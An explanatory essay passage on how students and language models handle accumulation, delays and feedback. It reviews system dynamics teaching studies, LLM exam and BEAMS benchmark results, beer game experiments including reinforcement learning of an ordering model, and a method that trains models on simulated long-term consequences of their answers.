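If a government's deficit grows by 5 per cent a year, its debt will eventually grow by about 5 per cent a year too. When the deficit begins to shrink, someone using the shortcut would expect the debt to shrink as well, but it keeps rising until the deficit disappears. The same applies to greenhouse gases. People were emitting them at about twice the rate at which natural processes removed them, so cutting emissions by a quarter would have halved the yearly increase in the atmosphere, but the total would still have risen. The shortcut therefore tends to fail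 when growth ends, which is when a government most needs the right answer.

### What a course changes

These students had already studied accumulation in calculus but did not apply it to a shop. In the autumn of 2008, Sterman tested whether a course about stocks and flows would work better, using his own students at MIT (Sterman 2009, *Does formal system dynamics training improve people's understanding of accumulation?*).

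On the first day, 255 students did the department store task. Of these, 51 per cent correctly answered one of the two questions about the stock and 38 per cent the other. By the ninth class they had spent two sessions on stocks and flows, read the relevant chapters of Sterman's textbook and completed an assignment. Sterman then gave 167 of them a different task, so that they could not rely on remembering the answers. Each student saw one of eight graphs of people entering and leaving a shop and had to draw a graph of the number inside. He compared their results with those of the class of 2007, which had done this drawing task on its first day.

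| Flows in the graph | Wrong without teaching (2007) | Wrong after teaching (2008) |
|---|---|---|
| Both constant | 21% | 15% |
| Inflow changing in a straight line | 46% | 15% |
| Inflow changing along a curve | 64% | 41% |
| All graphs | 46% | 25% |

The teaching roughly halved the errors. The share of students whose drawing copied the shape of a flow fell from 33 to 13 per cent. Students were not randomly assigned to the two classes, but the classes were similar in age, education and work experience, and the same teacher ran both tests in the same room.

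Students who had answered the stock questions correctly on the first day were no more likely than their classmates to do well on the later test. Sterman takes this as a sign that the course helped, since otherwise those who understood stocks at the start should have done better at the end. It could also mean that one or two questions are too few to show who understands accumulation.

Even after the course, a quarter of these highly trained students drew the wrong path, and two-fifths did so when the inflow followed a curve. They also had plenty of hints, because they took the test in a system dynamics class, soon after an assignment on stocks and flows, and it concerned the same kind of shop as the first-day test. Sterman asks whether they would recognise a stock outside the classroom, without such hints, and how long the skill would last, but his experiment can't show either. Most of the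 wider research he cites on transfer finds that people struggle to apply what they have learned to a different problem, even one with exactly the same structure.

Sterman reviews earlier studies of teaching, which give mixed results. In one by Kainz and Ossimitz, the average score on the simplest bathtub task rose from 36 to 54 per cent after a 90-minute lesson. But only 64 of the 94 students took the second test, and the weaker ones may have dropped out. The second test was also almost identical to the first, so students may have remembered the questions. In another study, 15 system dynamics students were no better than engineering students or first-year undergraduates at keeping simulated populations of rabbits and foxes in balance, but the groups were too small for this to be strong evidence.

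Pala and Vennix ran three experiments that come closer to testing transfer. In the first, system dynamics students improved more on the department store task than students taking a research methods course. In the second, students did worse on a factory problem after a full course than before it. In that problem, orders rise from 10,000 to 11,000 items a week, and production takes four weeks to respond. The factory's warehouse loses about 4,000 items in the meantime, so the factory must later make more than 11,000 a week to replace them. In the third experiment, on greenhouse gases, students did not improve significantly. All three experiments used the same questions before and after the course, which should have made improvement easier.

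A short course clearly helps people with problems similar to those it teaches, but there is little evidence that it helps them with problems that involve a delay or an unfamiliar subject.

### Language models take a graduate exam

Language models are trained on far more text about stocks and flows than any student on these courses has read. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Graduate-Level System Dynamics Exams*, Çetiner, Yücel and Barlas (2026) gave three models the midterm and final exams from a course at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul. (Barlas also built the invented epidemic.) Each model received the exam paper and a one-line request for the answers. The course instructor marked the models' answers the same way as those of the 28 students who had taken the exams in 2024.

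| Marks out of 100 | ChatGPT 5.2 | Gemini 3 | DeepSeek | Class average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midterm exam | 78 | 76 | 60 | 67 |
| Final exam | 72 | 76 | 67 | 59 |
| Short questions (midterm) | 100 | 100 | 90 | 74 |
| Drawing a stock from its flows, and the reverse (midterm) | 80 | 60 | 13 | 91 |
| Modelling a forest (midterm) | 76 | 76 | 64 | 58 |
| Criticising equations (final) | 87 | 93 | 87 | 34 |

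ChatGPT and Gemini scored above the class average in both exams, but below the best students. In the final, Gemini would have come eighth and ChatGPT ninth among the 31 candidates. Students' marks varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 20. Two exams are too few to say whether one language model is better than another.

The low marks for drawing seem to have a different cause from the errors on the department store problem. The language models usually described the shape of the curve in words instead of drawing it, which lost them marks even though most of the descriptions were reasonable. Foresight depends on a correct description, and ordinary software can draw the graph. DeepSeek also had more trouble than the others working out how a stock would behave, so its mark of 13 may partly reflect that difficulty. Çetiner and colleagues describe the results as a lower bound, since more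 detailed instructions might have produced drawings.

The language models' biggest advantage over the students was in criticising equations. This is encouraging for anyone who wants modellers to do the structure tests they tend to skip, but the result comes from one exam question.

The forest question shows what such an exam measures. It says that three-quarters of mature trees produce seeds each year, 800 seeds per tree on average, and that one seed in 10,000 grows into a young tree. Each mature tree therefore adds 0.75 × 800 ÷ 10,000, or 0.06, young trees a year. Young trees take ten years to mature, and mature trees live another 20. If $Y$ is the number of young trees and $M$ the number of mature ones, then

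$$\frac{dY}{dt}=0.06\,M-\frac{Y}{10},\qquad \frac{dM}{dt}=\frac{Y}{10}-\frac{M}{20}$$

The forest starts with 1,000 young trees and 3,000 mature ones. In the first year, about 100 trees mature and 150 die, so the number of mature trees falls at first, to about 2,830 after nine years, before rising. It rises because a mature tree adds 1.2 young trees in its lifetime (0.06 a year for 20 years), which is more than enough to replace it. The forest eventually doubles about every 108 years, without limit.

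To answer correctly, a candidate has to handle two stocks and a delay, and notice that the short-term decline will reverse. A real forest can't keep doubling, because its trees run out of ground and light. That limit isn't in the exam question, so a good exam answer leaves it out. A forester asking for advice might not mention the limit either, but an adviser who left it out would be wrong.

### Diagrams from invented words

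An exam like this cannot show how much of a language model's performance comes from reasoning and how much from memorized material, since textbooks and websites contain many similar problems. BEAMS, a project launched at the University at Buffalo in 2025 to test AI tools for modelling, avoids this problem in some of its tests by using nonsense words. It grew out of sd-ai, a set of open-source programs that pass a user's description to a language model and return a causal loop diagram or a simulation model.

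Suppose a passage states that more grelks lead to fewer dwimps, and that more dwimps lead to fewer grelks. The correct diagram has two arrows, both marked minus. They form a reinforcing loop, so an early lead for the grelks will grow. The words are invented, so nobody can work this out from prior knowledge of grelks. The program that writes each passage also produces its diagram, so there is only one right answer.

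The first results were already good. Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?*, tested 11 language models and found that OpenAI's o1 turned every passage into the right diagram. GPT-4o found all the arrows but sometimes gave them the wrong sign when the passage described a decrease, which also confuses many human beginners. For example, the arrow for "Fewer grelks lead to fewer dwimps" needs a plus sign, because both change in the same direction.

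*BEAMS* (Metcalf and Schoenberg, 2026) reports a wider set of tests on seven versions of Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Schoenberg works for isee systems, which sells modelling software, but anyone can inspect the tests. The table gives the lowest and highest scores.

| Task | Causal loop diagrams | Simulation models |
|---|---|---|
| Turn stated causes into a model | 83–100% (24 tests) | 78–89% (9 tests) |
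| Add stated causes to an existing model | 63–100% (8 tests) | 44–89% (9 tests) |
| Obey instructions, such as how many loops to include | 67–89% (18 tests) | 33–67% (18 tests) |
| Include the causes that experts consider essential | 0–33% (3 tests) | 33–67% (3 tests) |
| Correct errors in a model | | 0–43% (7 tests) |

Scores were highest where the text stated the causes. Metcalf and Schoenberg also tested the language models in a third role, as advisers that discuss a system dynamics model with its user. The advisers explained the model's behaviour correctly in 50 to 83 per cent of tests. They were given an analysis of which feedback loops dominate at each stage, so they mainly had to report it accurately.

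Gemini 3.1 Pro was much better at recognising errors in models than at correcting them. As an adviser, it identified the errors in all seven faulty models, but when it had to return a corrected model, it passed none of the seven tests. Metcalf and Schoenberg suggest giving the adviser's criticisms to the program that edits the model, which should narrow that program's task.

### Three tests of finding the causes

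The row about experts' causes is the most relevant to foresight. In these tests, a language model reads a short background text on a real subject, such as a pandemic or a change in an organisation, and builds a model of it. Experts have listed the variables and causal links that any good model of the subject must contain. The language model can use different wording and add extra links without penalty, but it fails if any required link is missing or has the wrong sign.

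Four of the seven language models passed one of the three tests on causal loop diagrams, and three passed none. With so few tests, each is worth 33 percentage points. A language model that could pass half of all such tests would still pass one or none out of three half the time. For a language model that passes one of the three, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 1 to 91 per cent. Testing seven language models doesn't make up for having so few tests, because they all took the same three, and one badly worded text could have made all of them fail a test.

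The marking is also strict. If an expert list contained five links and a language model had an 80 per cent chance of getting each one right, it would get all five right only about 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵). A model can therefore score low even when its diagrams are mostly right. But leaving out one link can ruin the advice, as leaving out the link between housing and migration would in Forrester's city model.

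The marking doesn't penalize extra links, so a language model could improve its score by drawing an arrow for every cause it can think of, including false ones. This is too generous, because a policy based on a false cause can do as much harm as one that overlooks a true cause.

Overall scores do not show any of this. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 89 per cent of the 53 diagram tests, but a language model could fail every test of finding causes and still score 94 per cent.

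In *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, Leitch (2026) ran the same 53 tests on a wider range of language models. OpenAI's o4-mini and two models that anyone can download, Kimi K2.5 and one version of DeepSeek V3.2, each passed two of the three tests of finding causes. GPT-5.1 passed none. Leitch suggests that language models that write out long reasoning before answering may have an advantage.

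The evidence for this is thin. Leitch's tables are inconsistent on some scores. One shows two passes for that version of DeepSeek and another shows none, and Leitch does not class it as a reasoning model anyway. He also reports each language model's best result from several settings, which favours lucky runs. A language model with a one in three chance of passing each test would pass at least two of three in 26 per cent of runs. If Leitch kept the best of five independent runs, the chance would rise to 78 per cent.

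Leitch's more useful finding is that several downloadable language models, when adding new causes to an existing diagram, dropped existing links and invented others to complete loops that the text only hinted at. Human modellers can make the same mistake if they look only for causes inside the model's boundary. Training a language model to look for feedback could make this worse unless the training also penalises invented loops.

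Developers have released stronger language models since these tests, but when Metcalf and Schoenberg presented BEAMS at a conference in July 2026, they reported the same scores for the same seven models. Newer models may do much better, but the published results don't show steady progress from one generation to the next. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher than the later Gemini 3.1 Pro in two of the three roles and tied with it as an adviser. Metcalf and Schoenberg wonder whether the more advanced models "overthink", but they have not tested this.

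Two other projects from 2026 found a similar pattern on new tasks. *Evaluating the Capabilities of AI-Enabled Tools to Build and Edit Models* added tests with larger simulation models divided into modules. The tools excelled at translating descriptions and modifying models but did less well at reasoning, and performance fell as tasks became more complex. In *PetriBench*, Koussios, Jäger and colleagues (2026) tested language models on Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules, rather like stocks that change in whole units. Accuracy fell as the networks became more complicated but improved when the language models had more computing time to answer.

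The Petri net problems test a different weakness from the experts' lists. Each problem supplies all the rules, and the difficulty is in following them. A language model can avoid this difficulty by writing a simulation for a computer to run, but the simulation will still lack any cause the model left out.

### Causes that nobody has mentioned

Metcalf and Schoenberg recommend that users give the language model a list of variables, the feedback loops they suspect and a description of the system dynamics model's boundary. This is sensible advice for a modeller who wants to save time, but it leaves the hardest part of the work to the human. A mayor who already knew that new homes attract migrants could ask for a diagram and get a good one, while one who didn't would ask only about homes and waiting lists and depend on the AI to bring up migration.

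Matching experts' list of likely causes is only a first step and does not establish structural validity, because experts can agree on a cause and be wrong. The aircraft modellers learned about the leasing companies only when their first forecast failed and they asked the client's sales staff why. Turning the written description into a diagram, however skilfully, would not have revealed these companies, because nobody had included them in it.

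The exams and the BEAMS tests of finding causes do not measure this ability, because they supply a text and mark the answer without letting the language model ask for more data or see its forecast fail. A better test could follow the example of Barlas's invented epidemic. A program could simulate a hospital or a city with a hidden structure, show the language model some records that fit several explanations, and let it choose what to measure or change next. The program would then score the language model's predictions for a policy not yet tried in the simulation. Unlike the existing tests, this one would penalize the language model for adding false feedback loops, because they would make its predictions less accurate.

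## The beer game, played by people and by language models

In the beer game, people run a system, whereas written tests of accumulation ask them to describe one. The results of each decision appear weeks later in the game, mixed with the results of other players' decisions. Management teachers have used the game since about 1960. Language models now play it too, and in 2026 researchers trained one on it.

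### One small change in demand

A retailer sells beer to customers and buys it from a wholesaler, who buys from a distributor, who buys from a factory. One player runs each stage, and the player's only decision each week is how much beer to order or, at the factory, to brew. The beer arrives three or four weeks later, or longer if the supplier has run out. Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case owed to a customer costs a dollar. The team tries to keep its total cost low, but players may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that.

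This simplified example, with invented numbers, shows how a sensible ordering rule can amplify that one change. Suppose each stage keeps enough beer in stock or on order to cover four weeks of expected sales, and each week moves its forecast a quarter of the way towards the latest sales figure. Suppose also that orders pass up the chain within the week and suppliers never run out.

| Week after the change | Customers buy | Retailer orders | Wholesaler orders | Distributor orders | Factory brews |
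|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 36 | 68 |
| 2 | 8 | 11 | 16 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 10.3 | 13.3 | 16.5 | 18 |
| 4 | 8 | 9.7 | 11.4 | 11.9 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 9.3 | 10.1 | 9.3 | 4 |

In week 1 the retailer sells eight cases and raises its forecast from four to five. Its target rises from 16 cases to 20, so it orders eight to replace what it sold and four to reach the new target. The wholesaler sees an order for 12, takes it as a sign that demand has changed and does the same. The increase doubles at every stage, from 4 cases at the customers to 64 at the factory. Four weeks later, the factory is brewing half as much beer as customers are buying.

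This growth in the swings from stage to stage is called the bullwhip effect. It happens in the example even though nobody forgets an order or gets the arithmetic wrong. Longer delays make the effect worse because each stage must keep more on order. A stage that kept eight weeks' sales would triple the rise instead of doubling it.

### Beer that players have already ordered

Real players do forget orders. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987, published in a journal in 1989), Sterman analysed 11 games with reliable records, played by 44 students and executives. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week. Stocks rose and fell in cycles of about 21 weeks, although demand had changed only once.

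The teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule that used no more information than the players had. Sterman chose the rule's settings by simulating the same game and keeping those that gave the lowest costs. The rule therefore benefited somewhat from hindsight, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

To find out what the players were doing wrong, he fitted a version of this rule to each player's orders:

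$$\text{order} = \text{expected sales} + \alpha\,(\text{target} - \text{stock} - \beta \times \text{beer on order})$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of the gap the player tries to close each week, and $\beta$ is the share of the beer on order the player takes into account. Orders cannot fall below zero. On average, the rule explained 71 per cent of the variation in orders. The best value of $\beta$ is 1, but the players averaged 0.34, and only five of the 44 took more than two-thirds of the beer on order into account.

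If a player is 20 cases short and has already ordered 20 extra, a $\beta$ of 0.34 means he counts only about seven of them. He acts as if he is still 13 short and orders more. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another meal each time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives. Most players blamed outside events for the swings, though their own orders had produced them.

In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) removed the usual business reasons for swings in orders and told every player how customer demand varied. The bullwhip effect persisted, so players can overreact to demand even when they know how it varies.

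### Language models against students

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) put a separate copy of a language model in charge of each stage. Every week the program gave each copy its stage's stock, backlog, latest order and latest delivery, and prompted it for the number of cases to order.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better than older models. Over 20 weeks, student teams at Georgia Tech had an average cost of 3,207, compared with 2,142 for GPT-5 mini and 7,093 for the older GPT-4o mini.

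But a few disastrous games raised the students' average. Among the 11 teams that Long and colleagues counted, the median cost was 1,735, and seven teams had lower costs than GPT-5 mini's average. (They excluded a twelfth team, with a cost of 208,920, as an anomaly.) So GPT-5 mini beat the student average but not the typical team. Qwen-3 4B, a small model that anyone can download, compared better with the students. Its average cost over 25 weeks was 1,585, almost the same as that of the best of the six student teams included for that length.

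Giving the language models more information did not always help, so missing information was only part of their trouble. When every stage could see what customers were buying that week, GPT-5 mini's cost fell by 18 per cent. Adding five weeks of past demand and an analysis of how much it varied helped GPT-4o mini greatly, but the more advanced models did worse than they had with the current week's figure alone. Showing the models how much beer they had on order brought little benefit and often made the swings worse.

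### Thirty identical games with different results

Long and colleagues ran each model 30 times with the same customers, rules and instructions.

| Model | Mean cost over 25 weeks | Worst of 30 games | Standard deviation as share of mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. These differences were barely visible in the retailer's orders but large at the factory, and they grew as the game went on. They appeared even when customers bought four cases every week.

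The chain amplifies a model's inconsistency in the same way as it amplifies changes in demand. Long and colleagues prove this for a simplified chain in which orders can be negative. If each stage keeps $\theta$ weeks' sales in stock or on order and moves its forecast a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the latest figure, then each stage multiplies the variance of the orders it receives by at least

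$$\Gamma = 1 + 2\theta\lambda + \frac{2\theta^2\lambda^2}{2-\lambda}$$

With the settings in the first table, $\theta$ is 4, $\lambda$ is a quarter and $\Gamma$ is about 4.1. If customer demand is steady but every stage's target varies randomly by the same amount, the standard deviation of the factory's orders is about 11 times that of the retailer's.

A common remedy for inconsistent answers is to ask the model many times and take the most frequent answer. The researchers tried this with 10 and then 100 answers for each order. Costly extremes remained, and repeated games still differed widely. Using the median answer instead gave similar results.

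Long and colleagues conclude that the models lack a stable ordering policy, so taking more samples reproduces the same poor reasoning. This explains the high costs better than the differences between games, because a model that was always wrong in the same way would place the same wrong orders every time. Close votes are a likelier source of the differences. If half the answers are 8 cases and half are 12, a vote of 100 answers is still nearly a coin toss, and the supply chain then amplifies whichever answer wins.

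Limiting each stage's total spending to twice the total customer demand worked better, cutting Qwen's mean cost by 22 per cent and its worst cost by 45 per cent. The limit prevents panic buying without improving anyone's judgement. But a real firm does not know total demand in advance, and a limit based on a bad forecast could stop it from meeting a real rise in sales.

### How the training worked

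Long and colleagues then trained Qwen-3 4B by reinforcement learning, in which a program makes a model's choices more or less likely depending on their results. The same model played all four stages. In each round of training, it played a group of complete games with randomly generated demand.

The program calculated every stage's weekly cost from its stock and backlog. It then credited each order with all the costs that the same stage incurred from that week to the end of the game, and compared the total with those for the same stage and week in the other games. The score for game $i$ was

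$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\bar{C}-C_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j (C_j-\bar{C})^2}}$$

where $C_i$ is the later cost in that game and $\bar C$ the average over the group. Here is an invented example for the wholesaler's order in week 10.

| Game | Cases ordered in week 10 | Wholesaler's costs from week 10 on | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 100 | +0.67 |
| B | 12 | 140 | +0.22 |
| C | 20 | 180 | −0.22 |
| D | 30 | 220 | −0.67 |

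The program adjusts the model so that in similar situations it is more likely to order 8 or 12 cases and less likely to order 20 or 30. A penalty stops the model from moving too far from its original version. The model then plays a new group of games, and the process repeats.

The training deals with delay by counting later costs. Beer ordered in week 10 has not arrived by the end of that week, so that week's cost doesn't show whether the order was wise. An order for 30 cases may even look good when it first arrives, because it ends a shortage, but later cause a surplus. The training leaves out costs from before week 10 because the order could not have affected them.

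A single score is still a poor measure of how good an order was, because the wholesaler's later costs also depend on its later orders, the other stages and the customers, whose average demand differed from game to game. The method relies on these influences averaging out over many games, which is practical only because simulating the chain takes little computation.

The researchers tried four ways of assigning costs to an order. They counted either the whole chain's costs or only those of the stage that placed the order, and either the costs from the whole game or only those that came after the order. Counting only the stage's own later costs, as described above, worked best.

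### What it learned

The training cut Qwen's mean cost from 1,585 to 952 and its worst cost in 30 games from 2,847 to 1,353. The standard deviation fell from 26 to 13 per cent of the mean. Even in its worst game, the trained model had a lower cost than the best student team. The improvement in the mean is about eight times its standard error, so luck in the 30 games cannot explain it. But these results come from only one trained model, and another training run might produce a different result.

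In training, average demand stayed the same throughout each game, while the test used the usual jump from four cases to eight. So the model had learned more than a list of orders for one sequence of customer demand, though the four stages, the delays and the costs were the same in both.

Long and colleagues also trained four separate models, one for each stage, each on its own stage's costs. But wide differences and extreme orders remained, and the mean cost was higher than the untrained model's 1,585. They conclude that a model optimising its own stage's costs does not learn to coordinate with the others.

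Their own results show that this explanation is incomplete, because the successful version also scored each order by its own stage's costs. The clear difference was that all four stages shared one model, which learned from every position in the chain. When each stage had a separate model, each model had only a quarter as many decisions to learn from in each game, and the models at neighboring stages were changing how they ordered while it learned. A fairer test of the explanation would train four separate models on the whole chain's costs.

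People may benefit from a shared view too. Wu and Katok (2005), in *Learning, communication, and the bullwhip effect*, found that orders varied significantly less when players practised the game and then worked out a strategy together.

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, found a related problem without training the models. They ran chains of four weaker DeepSeek or GPT models, then replaced one with a stronger model from the same family. At any stage above the retailer, the stronger model lowered its own costs but raised the chain's total. Both the weaker and the stronger models also undercounted what they had on order. Letting every stage see the others' stocks and backlogs reduced the swings, and the total cost was lowest when all four models were strong and shared this information. A firm that buys a better ordering system could therefore improve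 its own accounts while harming its suppliers and customers.

### Simple rules still win

The students are a weak benchmark, and Long and colleagues did not compare their trained model with an ordering formula. Other studies have compared untrained models with such a formula.

In a 2026 pilot, *Do LLM-based AI agents missteer accumulation processes like humans?*, people and ChatGPT agents managed a production process with two stocks for 25 simulated days. Each day they set the rate at which work entered, aiming to make output match a target. The ChatGPT agents did better than the people, but both did poorly compared with a rule based on Little's law. Under this law, the average amount of work in a process equals the rate at which work passes through multiplied by the time it takes. If a process takes four days and should deliver 10 items a day, it needs 40 items inside it. A manager who finds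 only 28 can tell that the process is 12 items short before the shortfall appears in output.

Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, tested much newer models in November. Their supply chain had a retailer, a wholesaler, an importer and an overseas factory, with a port between the last two. Every day, the formula ordered enough to bring stock plus goods on order up to a fixed target. They also simulated a rule with the average settings of Sterman's players.

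Some runs included a typhoon warning. On day 11 it gave a 50 per cent chance that the port would close for three days, and on day 15 an update either raised this to 70 per cent or lowered it to 30. In those runs, both rules added a calculated amount of extra stock at the importer.

| Who places the orders | Cost in normal weather | Share of goods on order counted | Change in expected cost from warnings |
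|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 593 | 100% | −8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 69–90% | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 47–80% | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 52–84% | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | at most 27% | +169 |
| Rule fitted to Sterman's players | 1,284 | 34% | −6 |

In normal weather, all four language models beat the rule based on human players, and Terra came within 4 per cent of the formula. Three of the four also counted a far larger share of what they had already ordered than people do. The behaviour of Sterman's players is therefore no longer a good description of how the best models order.

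The warnings of a port closure caused more trouble. A closure would hold up three days' supply at four units a day, or 12 units, so a 50 per cent chance of one justifies at most about six extra units. In simulations of 1,000 sequences of customer demand, the best response was for the importer alone to order about three extra units. Sol, Opus and Sonnet ordered roughly two to four times as much extra as a chain whose importer prepared for the full expected shortage. Their retailers and wholesalers stocked up too, although the port did not supply them directly.

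This can drain the importer's stock just before its supply stops. In the runs where the update pointed towards the port and the port then closed, the warning tripled the Sonnet importer's backlog, from 64 to 191 unit-days. Its wholesaler had ordered more both before and during the closure. Each order looked prudent given what that stage could see, but together the orders moved the reserve away from the importer, the only stage that needed it.

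The extra costs for Opus and Sonnet appeared in all ten demand sequences that Joo and colleagues tried. Those for Terra and Sol could be due to chance. All four models ran at a low reasoning setting, so more reasoning before each decision might have helped. The formula also had an advantage because Joo and colleagues had tuned its targets to this supply chain.

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with small studies of this kind. Three small models, including GPT-6 Luna, ran a supply chain adapted from a classroom game. All of them amplified changes in demand, partly because they often ordered nothing for several weeks and then a large batch. But when Amar replayed Luna's games with identical demand, in one case the variance of the supplier's orders went from 8 times that of customer demand to 134 times. In one set of three games, a fire at the supplier seemed to make the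 factory's swings about six times larger, but in another set it seemed to have hardly any effect.

In an early round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 requests failed, and the program recorded each failure as an order of zero. Anyone who read only the final figures would have blamed the model's judgement for those orders.

### Does the skill carry over?

Training on a simulator clearly improved a language model's control of the simulated system. That may be enough for a firm that wants help with its orders, provided the simulator resembles its supply chain. Long and colleagues tested their trained model only on the beer game, so we can't tell from their work whether it would also manage a different system better.

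Results for untrained models suggest that related skills often fail to carry over. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4.1 and a version of Gemini 2.5 overcame a common human bias when ordering stock for a single period, but had disappointing results on the bullwhip effect, where orders interact over time. *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared models on written business questions and on the beer game, with the model running only the retailer. When told to reason step by step, GPT-4.1 scored 76 per cent on the complex reasoning questions and DeepSeek-V3 scored 58. In the beer game, GPT-4.1's cost was about 54,000 and DeepSeek's about 25,000. Results can differ so much between identical games that one pair of costs is weak evidence of which model plays better. But across the methods and models tested, the study found that good scores on questions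 did not reliably lead to good decisions.

These studies test whether ability at one task predicts ability at another, not whether training on one improves the other. To test that, researchers could give the trained Qwen and the original a series of increasingly different problems, starting with a beer game that has longer delays or a fifth stage, then the two-stock production process, and finally a hospital waiting list that grows or shrinks in response to its own length. If the trained model's advantage disappeared as soon as the delays changed, it would have learned an ordering habit suited to one chain. If the advantage lasted through the hospital problem, that would be evidence that the model had learned to allow for corrections that have not yet taken effect.

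The beer game is also an unusually easy system to learn from. The model is trained and tested on the same simulator, so training leaves out none of the causes that matter in the test. The game also sets a cost for both things that can go wrong, having too much beer and having too little. If only beer in stock incurred a cost, the same training would teach the model to order nothing.

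## Language models trained on simulated consequences of their advice

Long and colleagues could train a model on the results of its own decisions in the beer game because a program could calculate what each order cost. No program can calculate what will happen if a city follows a language model's advice on housing, so researchers who want to train models on the effects of such advice have used language models to simulate those effects.

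### From an answer to its imagined consequences

*Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers mostly train models on immediate reactions to an answer. Such reactions catch insults and obvious crimes but can miss harm that takes months or years to appear. One of the paper's examples is Medicare Part D, which American lawmakers intended to make medicines affordable for older people, but which also created barriers for people on low incomes.

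The method starts with a user's request and a model's first answer. A language model lists events that could follow if the user acted on the answer, then events that could follow from each of those, one level at a time. It labels each event's likelihood and severity as low, medium or high, and its expected timing as within days, months or years. The search stops at a set depth, or earlier if every event on the latest level is unlikely.

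The program keeps the events that rank highest for likelihood and severity and lists the groups of people they would affect, such as small business owners or rural communities. It then simulates how each group would be affected and what would worry its members. The original model revises its answer using these simulated reactions and a summary of the main events.

Suppose a mayor asks for help planning 10,000 low-cost homes. At the first level of events, families might leave overcrowded flats. At the second, people might move to the city for the homes, and at the third, more people might compete for each job. An imagined complaint from unemployed residents might then lead the model to suggest keeping some land for employers.

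All this takes time. If three new events follow each event, four levels contain 3 + 9 + 27 + 81, or 120 events. Sun and colleagues therefore also trained a model to give the revised kind of answer straight away, using 12,000 requests from an existing collection. For each request, the training compares a preferred answer $R_w$ with a less preferred one $R_l$ and tries to reduce

$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P(R_w)}{P_0(R_w)}-\log\frac{P(R_l)}{P_0(R_l)}\right]\right)$$

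Here $P$ is the probability that the model now gives an answer, $P_0$ is the probability before training, and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The constant $\beta$, set to 0.1, controls how far the model may move from its original version. At the start both fractions are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the preferred answer ten times as likely and the other a tenth as likely, the loss falls to 0.49.

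This formula does not depend on what happens when somebody takes the advice, so an answer revised to avoid an imagined harm counts as an improvement even if the harm would never have occurred. In the beer game, by contrast, an order that led to high costs got a low score.

### How the revised answers scored

Sun and colleagues tested foresight with 100 requests focused on indirect harm, meaning harm that is not immediately obvious. The requests cover subjects such as education, work and relationships, and contain nothing openly harmful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the requests and people checked them. Models' recognition of the harmful requests improved by over 20 per cent when the models imagined the consequences first.

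This result is the most directly relevant to foresight, but the test favours the method. A language model listed possible long-term consequences of each request, and people then labelled the request by judging whether the model's reasoning led to a believable harm. They could also use their own knowledge, but a harm that language models tend to overlook could easily be missing from both the method's projections and the correct answers. The test is also a poor measure of false alarms because most of the requests are harmful, so a model that labelled every request harmful would do well.

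Sun and colleagues also drew 100 requests from each of three existing collections of safety tests. For each request, GPT-4o chose the better of two answers or declared a tie. The table shows wins and losses for the answers revised after imagining consequences.

| Model answering | Rival method | AdvBench | SafeRLHF | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | Step-by-step reasoning | 95–1 | 83–9 | 61–28 |
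| Vicuna 13B | Choosing the best of several answers | 95–2 | 77–13 | 52–31 |
| Vicuna 13B | Debate between several agents | 92–2 | 76–14 | 54–25 |
| GPT-4o mini | Step-by-step reasoning | 99–1 | 71–23 | 55–41 |
| GPT-4o mini | Choosing the best of several answers | 99–0 | 62–18 | 52–39 |
| GPT-4o mini | Debate between several agents | 99–0 | 61–18 | 50–39 |

The most lopsided results, on AdvBench, are the least informative about foresight, because its short, blunt requests for harmful material can be refused without working out how society would respond. In the Vicuna rows, GPT-4o mini simulated the consequences, so some of the gain may have come from a better model's knowledge. When GPT-4o mini both simulated the consequences and answered the requests, the lead over debate shrank on SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. A score of 50 to 39 is weak evidence of any advantage, because a fair coin tossed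 89 times gives at least 50 heads about one time in seven.

Many of the harmful requests in WildGuardMix are embedded in long stories, which Sun and colleagues found interfered with the projections. The trained model, which answered without first making a projection, still beat models trained by two established methods. But many more comparisons were ties, including 61 per cent of those against one of these models on AdvBench.

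### The projections as a model of society

Each arrow in these projections runs from one event to a later one. A chain can still follow a loop for a while, such as from new homes to new residents to scarcer jobs to fewer newcomers. But the events have no quantities, so the chain cannot show where the city will settle. In the earlier calculation based on Forrester's argument, the new homes left 76 jobs per 100 households if they used empty land and 72 if they replaced businesses. Both results would appear as "jobs become scarcer". Likewise, "the bather turns up the tap and the water gets warmer" describes a bather whether or not he scalds himself.

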